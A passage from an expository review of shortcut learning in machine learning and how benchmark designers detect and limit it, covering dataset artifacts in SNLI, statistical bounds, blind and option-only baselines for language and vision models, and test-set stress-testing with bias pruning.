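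This objection disposes of many strange functions, but shortcuts are often simpler than the intended rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that this can mislead a small network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is

y = −x₁x₂,

which is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. Neither number is any use without the other. The third number, x₃, equals the answer in a proportion 1 − λ of the inputs, so a network can do well by copying it.

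They trained the network by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the network slightly after each batch of examples. If λ is small enough, and shrinks as the lists get longer, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where x₃ equals the answer and 0% on inputs where it does not. This happens even when the network is given about as much data as it would need to learn the real rule if x₃ were uninformative. On a test where λ is 1%, a system that only copied x₃ would score 99%. When λ stays constant as the lists get longer, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule but also retains the shortcut.

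A preference for simplicity can also help. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to minimise a total cost:

cost of describing the rule + cost of describing the data, given the rule.

A crude shortcut has a short description, but each error it makes adds to the length needed to describe the data. As the data grow, the errors accumulate until a more complex rule gives a shorter total description. This never happens if the shortcut makes no errors on the data. Sometimes the unreliable cue is the more complicated one, and a learner with less data avoids it because describing it would add more length than it saves.

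A network's preference for simple features depends on how engineers build it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used collages of handwritten digits and photographs. A standard network relied mostly on the digits, which are simpler. Changing the activation function, the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input, shifted the preference towards the digits or the photographs but did not completely prevent shortcut learning. A benchmark designer usually has no control over such choices, and the systems to be tested may not exist yet.

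### Testing everything

Some tasks are small enough to test completely. A computer can check all 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs, and a perfect score then leaves only one possible function from inputs to answers. This excludes every shortcut that gives a wrong answer on any input, but not shortcuts that are always right, such as adding up digits to test divisibility by 3 or looking up answers in a table with 1,048,576 entries.

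Complete testing is also impossible for most of the capabilities that interest researchers. At a million sentences per second, testing Miller's 10^30 sentences of 20 words would take about 30 quadrillion years, and sentences of other lengths would remain. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares benchmarks for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" with a museum in a *Sesame Street* book. The museum, which has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside.

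### Generating new items

A designer can instead write a program that produces new items for every test. A table of old answers is then nearly useless, and so are rules that happen to fit only the items a system has seen. *ABD* (2026) shows the benefit with a benchmark in which a model sees several small artificial worlds and proposes a logical rule that accounts for the exceptions in them, using as few exceptions as possible. When the researchers applied these rules to new worlds from the same generator, the rules that still worked typically needed about one more unnecessary exception per world than they had in the original worlds. The two sets were not an exact match because the original worlds had gone through an extra selection step that made them harder, but that difference would not explain why the rules did worse on the new worlds.

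Adding items does not remove regularities in the process that generates them. Suppose a program writes arithmetic problems and uses the word "altogether" only when the solution is to add. A system can exploit that word however many problems the program writes. LaBonte and Muthukumar drew every training batch afresh, and their network still learned the shortcut. Any actual test also has only a finite number of items.

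Block considered the related objection that a judge could defeat his machine by making the length of the conversation unpredictable. He replied that people could not pass a test of unlimited length either, because they die. A test that no human could pass would be a poor definition of intelligence.

### Secret random samples

The most powerful objection comes from statistics. Suppose a designer draws n items independently at random from some distribution and keeps them secret until a system is finished. Let p be the system's accuracy over the whole distribution and p̂ its accuracy on the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives

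P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must equal 0.05, so ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 1,000 items, ε is about 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. If a system scores 90%, the designer can be 95% confident that its accuracy over the distribution is between 85.7% and 94.3%. With 10,000 items, the margin is about 1.4 points.

This holds for any system, and it makes the enormous count matter much less. A system that is wrong on one 20-bit input in 1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of getting 10,000 random items right. The no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict this, because they average over every way of labelling the unseen inputs, whereas Hoeffding's inequality keeps the labels fixed and averages over the random choice of items.

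But p is the accuracy on the distribution that the designer sampled, so a shortcut that works throughout that distribution raises p. Hans would have done well on 1,000 secret, random sums if every questioner had known the answers. Similarly, Gururangan and colleagues' program scored 67% on SNLI without the premises, which is a good estimate of its score on further pairs written in the same way. Random sampling makes such an estimate precise, but does not ensure that it measures the ability to infer.

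The guarantee does not extend to other distributions either. D'Amour and colleagues describe an i.i.d. test as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. Their 50 image classifiers performed as expected on such data, but that did not show how they would perform on pixelated pictures.

Reusing a test also weakens the guarantee. If 1,000 systems take the same 1,000-item test, the margin of error that covers all of them at once grows to about 7.3 points, and this margin holds only if nobody has adjusted a system after seeing its score.

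### What a finite test can exclude

Every finite test of an open-ended task has some shortcut that would pass it, but that doesn't mean a single shortcut would pass every such test. Once designers can describe a shortcut that gives wrong answers on some inputs, they can add those inputs to the benchmark.

A finite test can exclude a whole class of shortcuts, including ones that nobody has discovered. Suppose a designer builds an inference benchmark in which each hypothesis appears three times, with one premise that entails it, one that contradicts it and one that does neither. A system that ignores the premise and always gives the same answer to a given hypothesis will get exactly one of the three right, so it will score 33.3% whether it relies on the word "nobody", on sentence length or on a pattern too subtle for people to notice.

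According to *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026), a benchmark fails if a system without the target mechanism can satisfy it. Taken literally, this standard rules out every finite benchmark, because a table of the benchmark's answers would pass. The standard is useful when designers apply it to a specified list of alternatives, and Kalaitzidis's procedure includes checking whether a benchmark can separate the capability from simpler substitutes.

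The three-premise design would not stop a system from counting the words that the premise and hypothesis share, if that count happened to predict the label. The designer could balance the count to exclude this second class of shortcut, but no finite number of such fixes would exclude every shortcut.

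## Why larger or better balanced datasets still contain shortcuts

A designer who finds a shortcut in a dataset might collect more data or balance the data. Collecting more data averages out accidental patterns but preserves any habit shared by the people who wrote the examples. Balancing, such as making a telltale word appear equally often with every answer, removes only the patterns that the designer thought to balance.

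### How a small bias survives

Gardner and colleagues made the point about size precise with a simple model of how people write items. In the model, a worker thinks of a film review at random, which is either favourable or unfavourable. Of the possible reviews containing "amazing", half are favourable. If the review contains "amazing" but is unfavourable, it seems odd, and with probability r the worker discards it and thinks of another. Reviews that aren't discarded go into the dataset.

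Out of 2,000 ideas containing "amazing", the worker keeps all 1,000 favourable ones and 1,000 × (1 − r) of the unfavourable ones. The replacements go through the same selection, so they do not change the proportions. In the finished dataset,

p(favourable | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The probability that a review containing the word is favourable is 1/2 if the worker discards nothing, and 1 if the worker discards every unfavourable review with the word. If the worker discards a tenth of those unfavourable reviews (r = 0.1), the dataset keeps 1,000 favourable reviews with the word for every 900 unfavourable ones, and the probability is 0.526.

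The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so collecting more reviews brings the observed share closer to 52.6%, not 50%. If p is the expected share and n is the number of reviews with the word, the observed share typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 reviews, that is 5 percentage points, enough to hide a bias of 2.6 points. For 10,000 reviews, it is half a point, so the bias is easy to see.

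To decide whether a word's bias is more than chance, Gardner and colleagues calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share and p₀ the share expected without bias. Among thousands of words, some will look biased by accident. They therefore divide their significance level of 1% by the number of words, which is 28,000 in SNLI, and a word fails the test only if z exceeds about 4.96. With two possible answers and r = 0.1, the expected share crosses that line after roughly 9,000 occurrences. With r = 0.01, it takes nearly a million.

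Gardner and colleagues conclude that larger datasets are more likely to contain artifacts. This is partly a matter of definition, because they count a bias as an artifact only if it is statistically detectable. A random 24% sample of SNLI contained far fewer artifacts than the full dataset, although the same workers had written it with the same habits. But a system that learns from more examples can also exploit a slight bias more dependably. It can also combine weak cues. If a review contained 101 independent words that each pointed to the right answer 52.6% of the time, following the majority would be right about 70% of the time.

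Hiring more writers helps when their habits differ, because one writer's bias can offset another's. It does not help with habits that writers share because of common usage or because they follow the same instructions, as SNLI's many writers did.

### Slight biases in SNLI

SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. A word that occurs 100 times fails Gardner and colleagues' test only if one label accounts for more than about 57% of its occurrences, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times the threshold is about 36%. Pointwise mutual information, which Gururangan and colleagues used, does not give more weight to frequent words. Gardner and colleagues therefore found many more artifacts, including very common words that are only slightly associated with one label, such as "for" and "to".

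To check whether models had learned these biases, they gave single words, with the other sentence left blank, to ALBERT, a small language model already trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it and the 50 with the weakest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the strongly linked words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a different model, trained on an inference dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was only 2.2 points. That fits the idea that models learn a bias more thoroughly from more data, although the two cases also differ in other ways.

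Gardner and colleagues warn that one-word items are very unnatural, and that a model might treat the same words differently in a full sentence. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a screening test that avoids this problem by using real texts. The test selects texts that contain a suspected cue but whose correct label differs from the one the cue suggests. It then checks whether the model predicts the suggested label more often in these texts than in texts without the cue. Cues that pass this screen are then checked with edited texts.

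### Ordinary language is unbalanced

In Gardner and colleagues' model, words start out evenly split between labels, and any departure comes from the writers' bias. Eisenstein objects that this assumption is too strong, because departures also arise when nobody is biased. Suppose diners use a negated verb 10% of the time, whether or not they liked the food. Then 90% of favourable reviews contain "was delicious" and 10% contain "wasn't disappointing", while 90% of unfavourable reviews contain "was disappointing" and 10% contain "wasn't delicious". If both kinds of review are equally common, 90% of the reviews containing "delicious" are favourable, because people seldom negate.

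"Delicious" and "wasn't" would both be uninformative only if diners used negation half the time. A realistic grammar would add many more such conditions, so Eisenstein expects language that satisfies all of them to be "vanishingly rare". A high z is therefore not proof that the writers did anything wrong or that a designer should remove the word. He recommends focusing on words like "pizza", which can predict the answer without affecting it.

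The objection is a good reason not to treat every correlation as a defect, but the conclusion about size still holds, whatever the starting share. If 90% of honest reviews containing "delicious" are favourable and workers discard a tenth of the unfavourable ones, the favourable share rises to 90.9% and stays there however many reviews they write.

### Balancing pairs and longer combinations

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that single words can mislead a system, and argue that balancing them is not enough. They illustrate this with a training set of four phrases:

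| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | favourable |
| very bad | unfavourable |
| not good | unfavourable |
| not bad | favourable |

Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A system could get a perfect score on these phrases by learning what "not" means or by memorising the four pairs. On new phrases, though, a system that has memorised "very good" as favourable will get "not very good" wrong and can only guess at "good" on its own.

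The obvious next step is to balance pairs as well, but this can destroy the task. Schwartz and Stanovsky use the XOR function, whose answer is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match:

00 → 0, 01 → 1, 10 → 1, 11 → 0.

Suppose two bits predict the answer together, but neither does alone. To stop the pair from predicting it, a designer has to add each pair again with the opposite answer, and then the bits contain no information about the answer. Likewise, if a designer balances every combination of words in a text dataset, up to the length of the longest document, each complete document appears equally often with every label, so no system can do better than chance.

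Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balance would remove the shortcuts and keep the task. It can in artificial cases. For example, their table marks the added XOR items with a star, and a system could learn that the star reverses the answer. No single feature or pair of features is then informative, but all three together determine the answer. Ordinary language rarely works like this, for the reason Eisenstein gives. Designers also lack the data to balance most word pairs. SNLI's 28,000 words can form 784 million ordered pairs, but the corpus has about 570,000 items, so most pairs never occur.

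They also doubt that full balance is desirable, because it would remove the default assumptions that readers rely on. They cite an estimate that a text states only 12% of the information it conveys. Readers assume that an elephant is taller than a zebra unless something suggests otherwise, and a system could not learn this from data in which zebras were taller half the time. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they want systems to unlearn.

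Such defaults can cause errors. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave this sentence to a language model trained on film reviews: "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The model labelled the review favourable with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence doesn't indicate whether the surprise was pleasant. They suggest that systems should be able to decline to answer, or ask for more information, when the context is insufficient. A benchmark can include some items that call for a sensible default and others in which the context overrides it.

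### Models that have not trained on the benchmark

Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument applies to systems trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another. Researchers often test large language models on a benchmark without first training them on it, because the models have already learned from large amounts of general text. The benchmark then does not have to supply training examples, so the four XOR items can test a model that has already learned the rule. Only complete balance remains impossible, because it would require the same text to have two correct answers.

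A model that has not been trained on SNLI cannot learn from it that "cat" signals contradiction in that dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend building large test sets and giving models few or no training examples. They add that a model could still pick up correlations from those few examples or from its earlier training.

The evidence that models use shortcuts on standard benchmarks is suggestive but not conclusive. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers to predict the answers to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models from the words, word pairs and readability of the questions. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, exceeded 0.2 on nine benchmarks and 0.6 on some, including a test of spatial reasoning.

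Pacchiardi and colleagues then compared the scores of 44 language models on the items that the classifiers had got right and the items they had got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the items that the classifiers had got right. These differences were significant only at the 10% level after correction for multiple comparisons, and those items may simply have been easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues also did not establish how the models would have learned the cues, though they mention contamination and training on similar questions as possible routes.

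Shortcuts can also come from the model rather than from how the benchmark was written. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) found that models are more likely to judge that a premise entails a hypothesis when the hypothesis probably appeared in their training text, whatever the premise. It also tested whether models rely on word frequency. "Sprint" entails "run", and the more general word is usually more common, so comparing frequencies often gives the right answer without reasoning about meaning.

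*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) tested the language model Llama-70B on extracting facts such as drug use from text, without giving it any examples. It wrongly inferred drug use in 66% of the cases involving alcohol and 61% of those involving smoking. Telling it to reason step by step reduced these figures to 34% and 26%. With an explicit warning not to assume drug use without evidence, the figure for alcohol was still 41%.

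In ImageNet, a standard dataset for training image classifiers, many of the training pictures in the carton category have a Chinese watermark across the middle. When Li, Evtimov and colleagues added a similar watermark to every picture in ImageNet's validation set, the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4% (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023).

Li and colleagues also tested versions of CLIP, a model that learns from captioned pictures on the web, without training them on ImageNet. The watermark improved recognition of cartons by 12 percentage points in a version trained on 400 million pictures and by 16 in a larger one trained on 2 billion, so five times as much data had not removed the shortcut. They also found watermarked cartons in CLIP's training data, which probably explains why the watermark helped.

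Balancing a test is still worthwhile for such models because it stops a shortcut from improving their scores. If half of the people in a test who drink also use drugs, a system that infers drug use from drinking gets half of those cases wrong. The model still has the association after the test is balanced. Designers can also balance a test only for associations they know about.

### Removing one shortcut at a time

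"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma", by Li and colleagues, examines how reducing a system's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. To study this under controlled conditions, they built UrbanCars, a set of pictures in which a system has to classify a car as an urban or country type. Each picture has a background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The test pictures include every combination of car, background and object.

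One of the tested methods resamples the training pictures so that a chosen cue no longer predicts the answer. The table gives its accuracy on the usual mixture of pictures and how many percentage points that accuracy falls when one or both cues point to the wrong answer.

| Cue balanced in training | Usual accuracy | Loss if background misleads | Loss if object misleads | Loss if both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
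| Neither | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background | 92.6% | None | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | None | 62.4 |
| Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Balancing the object made the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds about four times as large. Balancing both cues nearly eliminated the losses, but usual accuracy fell to 71.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of the training pictures, so there were probably too few to build a balanced set of a useful size. Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate final layer of the network for each known cue. It kept all three losses below 6 points with a usual accuracy of 96.7%, but it requires the designer to know what the cues are.

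Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how removing one shortcut can make a system fail because of another. In the paper's model, the system adds up weighted evidence from the intended feature and the shortcuts. Suppose the car has a weight of 3, the background 2 and the object 4. When only the object points to the wrong answer, the total for the right answer is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the system is correct. Removing the background leaves 3 − 4 = −1, and the system is wrong. The object's weight is unchanged, but the background no longer helps to offset it.

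Alavi proved that in the same model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures, though it can lower accuracy on others. For example, when both cues mislead, the total is 3 − 2 − 4 = −3, and removing the background raises it to −1.

Experiments with bird photographs showed the same pattern. The shortcuts were the background and a watermark, which Alavi removed by randomising them in the training pictures. Randomising only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, and randomising only the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and 98.2% with both randomised. In a test with eight artificial shortcuts, randomising four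 lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 percentage points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading.

A language model can also stop acting on a cue while still representing it internally. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) found that the harder a training method pushed models away from known biases, the more of the bias their internal representations contained.

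A repaired benchmark can still contain shortcuts. TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods. Its original multiple-choice version was open to test-taking tricks such as picking the odd one out, so its designers released a new version in 2025 with only two answers per question. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of those answers, including their length and the number of negations and hedging words. Without seeing the questions, the classifier told correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

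Negation was the most useful cue, and it is partly legitimate, because the right response to a misconception is often to deny it. Namjoo and colleagues selected 476 of the 790 questions, and their classifier scored only 52.2% on this subset. They warn that this result limits only the leakage their six features can detect, and that richer features may reveal more.

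## Testing a benchmark by removing or changing parts of its items

Pfungst showed what Hans relied on by hiding the questioner from him. A benchmark designer who does not know which cue a system uses can instead remove the information the task is meant to require. If systems still answer visual questions correctly without the pictures, the questions can be answered some other way. Designers can also change a detail that should affect the answer and check whether the system's answer changes accordingly.

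### Visual questions without pictures

A partial-input baseline is a system that receives only part of each item, too little to solve the intended task. One example is the program that classified SNLI hypotheses without their premises. For visual benchmarks, the usual version is a blind test, which withholds the picture or video.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the pictures or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had when the pictures or videos were included. The researchers did not tell the models that anything was missing, and the models often described pictures that did not exist.

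That percentage includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so guessing gets half of them right. A model that scored 80% with the scans and guessed without them would keep 62.5% of its accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading models they tested, which did have the X-rays, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck cannot explain this result, so a high score on ReXVQA does not require the ability to read an X-ray.

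The result of a blind test depends on how the tester words the prompt. GPT-5.1 usually did worse when testers told it that the picture was missing and asked for a best guess than when they left the picture out without saying so. Asadi and colleagues suggest that being told makes the model stop using patterns it would otherwise exploit, although they did not examine its internal workings. Designers often screen questions by telling the model that the picture is missing, so they may keep some questions that it can answer without the picture.

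Asadi and colleagues also cleaned three benchmarks by deleting every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the picture, which left only 23–26% of the questions. Some of the deleted questions were probably sound, because a model can guess the right answer by chance. MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, offers up to five options per question. If three models guessed independently on a five-option question, at least one would be right 49% of the time.

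The scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This is possible because the cleaning kept only questions that the model had got wrong without the picture. A model that ignored pictures and always gave the same answer to the same question would score zero. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures.

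They also report that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places in the rankings on two of the three benchmarks. Their new order depends on about 5 questions out of 428 on one benchmark and 10 out of 514 on the other, so the swaps could easily be chance.

### A shortcut that exists may go unused

A high partial-input score shows that the items can be solved in an unintended way, but not that a system given the whole item solves them that way. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaway clues. A person who can't see the context has to use the clues, but one who can see it may still learn to do the task properly.

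To test this, they trained the language model RoBERTa on SNLI. It scored 70% when given only the hypotheses and 91% when also given the premises. They then chose 300 items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting program had answered correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl walks the ox in a green field, so the correct label is contradiction. In the new premise, she rides it through the Sahara, so the correct label is entailment.

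A system that relied only on the hypothesis would have kept its old answer and got every edited item wrong. RoBERTa got about 73% right, so it clearly used the new premises. The word-counting program, which also saw both sentences, got 16%. RoBERTa's result is still well below 91%, and it was right only 42% of the time when an edit turned a neutral item into an entailment. Clues in the hypothesis may explain some of these errors, but the edited items could also be harder for other reasons.

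### Answering from the options alone

In a multiple-choice benchmark, the tester can withhold the question and leave only the options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's training items where these existed. Otherwise, they trained it on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

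| Benchmark | Guessing | Trained on options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, revised two-option version | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag (corrected part of HellaSwag) | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate subjects) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic questions with pictures) | 10% | 51% |

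Two of these benchmarks had already been screened for such problems. GoldenSwag's designers selected items partly to make the benchmark harder to answer from the options alone, and it was harder for models without special training. But a model with such training did better on GoldenSwag than on the original. MMMU-Pro's designers had removed questions that text-only models could answer, yet Qwen3-4B answered half of the remaining items correctly without seeing the question or the picture.

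MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and a language model wrote the added wrong options. This made guessing harder, but the shortcut became relatively more useful. Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models make such shortcuts a bigger problem.

Training makes a large difference, since without it Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues also accept that a model given the question might not use these patterns.

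Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested how models without special training answer multiple-choice questions when they see only the options. All twelve models scored well above chance. The highest score was GPT-5's 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning in writing before answering significantly improved scores in 25 of 36 comparisons when models had the question, but in only 15 when they did not.

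Some of the written reasoning clearly relied on a shortcut. In one item, the options for what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat, were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one that did not belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

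More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, when a model tried to work out the question, the question it inferred matched the real one for 83% of correct answers and 9% of incorrect ones. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treat it only as soft evidence.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an automatic check. Three language models see only the answer options, choose an answer and guess the question. The check flags an item only if the models choose the right answer but guess the wrong question. On the original TruthfulQA, adding the condition about the guessed question reduced the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%.

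Whether the other 77% are harmless depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Working out from "Styrofoam plates", "motor oil" and "medicine" that a question is probably about recycling takes knowledge, so the problem is less serious for a test of knowledge than for a test of reading, where the system should have to read the question. Memory could also explain some of the correct guesses. The same check found 47% of TruthfulQA's items on the web.

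*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes another control, which tests a particular model directly by pairing each question with the options from a different question. A model that chooses by reading the question should then fall to chance, while one that recognises correct options by how they look should still score above chance.

The most direct way to stop a system from exploiting the options is to remove them and ask for a written answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the two formats on questions about the news. Multiple-choice scores were about 11 percentage points higher for the strongest models and 21 points higher for the weakest. Part of that difference comes from lucky guesses and from systems recognising answers they could not have recalled, rather than from shortcuts. Written-answer tests need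 questions with definite answers and a grader that can recognise those answers in different words.

### Why a low score does not clear a benchmark

If a system scores no better than chance on part of each item, a designer might conclude that the benchmark has no shortcut. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI that refutes this. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The pair of code words gave away the label:

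| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears with all three labels, so a system given only one sentence learns nothing about the label from the code word. If the system is given both sentences, it can score 100% by memorising the labels for nine combinations of code words, without understanding English.

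Feng and colleagues then looked for natural shortcuts of this kind in the real SNLI. A classifier based on BERT scored 70.1% from the hypotheses alone. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, which means it solved about 15% of the items it had got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the premise's last noun was "camera". A person could not work out from "camera" that the boy isn't crying, but children who face a camera in SNLI's photo captions are usually smiling, so the combination points to contradiction.

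A partial-input test can therefore rule out only shortcuts that use the part it supplies. A blind test cannot detect shortcuts inside the picture, such as recognising a cow by the grass. Even for the part supplied, a low score may only mean that the system was too weak to find a shortcut or had no chance to learn it.

### Training on the test set

Most blind tests use a model as it comes, so they measure only what the model can already do without the picture. Brown and colleagues argue that designers should also find out what a model could learn to do. Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, trains a text-only model on the benchmark's own questions and answers before release. It works as follows:

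1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Train a language model on the text of four folds, including the correct answers but no pictures.
3. Score the model on the remaining fold.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the one left out.

Each question x then has a bias score, s(x), from a model that never trained on that question. For a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is a mark that gives partial credit for close answers. The benchmark's overall score is the average over all N questions:

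TsT score = (1/N) Σ s(x).

A high average could come from patterns in the test or from what the model already knew. Brown and colleagues separate the two by subtracting the model's zero-shot score, which is its score before this training. Their main model was Qwen2-7B. The last column below gives the accuracy of GPT-4o, a larger model, without pictures or any training on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B zero-shot | After training on other folds | Change in points | GPT-4o blind |
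|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The two benchmarks with large gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, generate many of their questions from templates, which leave regularities that a model can learn. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is never correct in the 42 questions that include one. In VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of filmed rooms, a simple statistical program predicted object sizes mostly from the average for each kind of object. It did much better on objects like dishwashers, whose longest dimension averages 90 centimetres and typically varies by only about 3, than on objects like ceiling lights,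 which vary by 56.

GPT-4o's blind score of 52.3% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, looks worse than any result on VSI-Bench, but Brown and colleagues attribute it mostly to knowledge the model already had. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from MMMU's other questions, which suggests that the test has few patterns to learn. Among the models they compared, larger language models had higher blind scores on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench. Their experiment doesn't rule out that GPT-4o had also seen some MMMU questions in training. In either case, balancing the answers would do little for MMMU, and its designers would need questions that a well-informed reader could not answer without the picture.

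The method also finds problems that an ordinary blind test misses. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about 25%, the level expected from guessing, on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and MMStar, a benchmark built from questions that require a picture. Training raised its score by 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 points on MMStar.

Brown and colleagues regard the result as a stress test, not as an estimate of ordinary performance, because systems under evaluation do not get to train on the test answers. But a system can learn the same patterns from other data made in the same way. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, about different rooms. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the apparent improvement in spatial understanding did not require seeing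 the rooms.

The figures depend somewhat on the method. MMMU's change is −0.7 when measured by the probability of the correct option, but +5.4 when measured by the share of questions answered correctly. CV-Bench's gain varied between about 13 and 18 points when the researchers repeated the procedure. VSI-Bench's gain was steadier, falling only to 17.0 when all questions about the same scene were in the same fold, so the model was not just learning facts about particular rooms.

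### What pruning achieved and what it cost

A designer can rewrite a question with a high s(x), vary its answers, leave it unchanged or delete it. For deletion, Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite, an earlier filtering algorithm. Their version, Iterative Bias Pruning, scores every question, deletes a batch of the highest-scoring ones and rescores the rest, because each deletion changes which answers are predictable. It stops when it has deleted a set number of questions or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold.

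They also made a version by hand, VSI-Bench-Debiased, using separate rules for each type of question, such as deleting questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. The rules deleted 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

Deleting half of a test can change scores for many reasons, so Brown and colleagues compared each method with deleting the same number of questions at random. They measured the gap between a model's scores with and without the videos. The table gives the results for LLaVA-Video-7B after training on VSI-Bench's templates.

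| Version of VSI-Bench | With videos | Without videos | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| 54% deleted at random | – | – | 12.2–12.4 |
| 54% deleted by the algorithm | – | – | 14.1–14.7 |
| 54% deleted by hand-written rules | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

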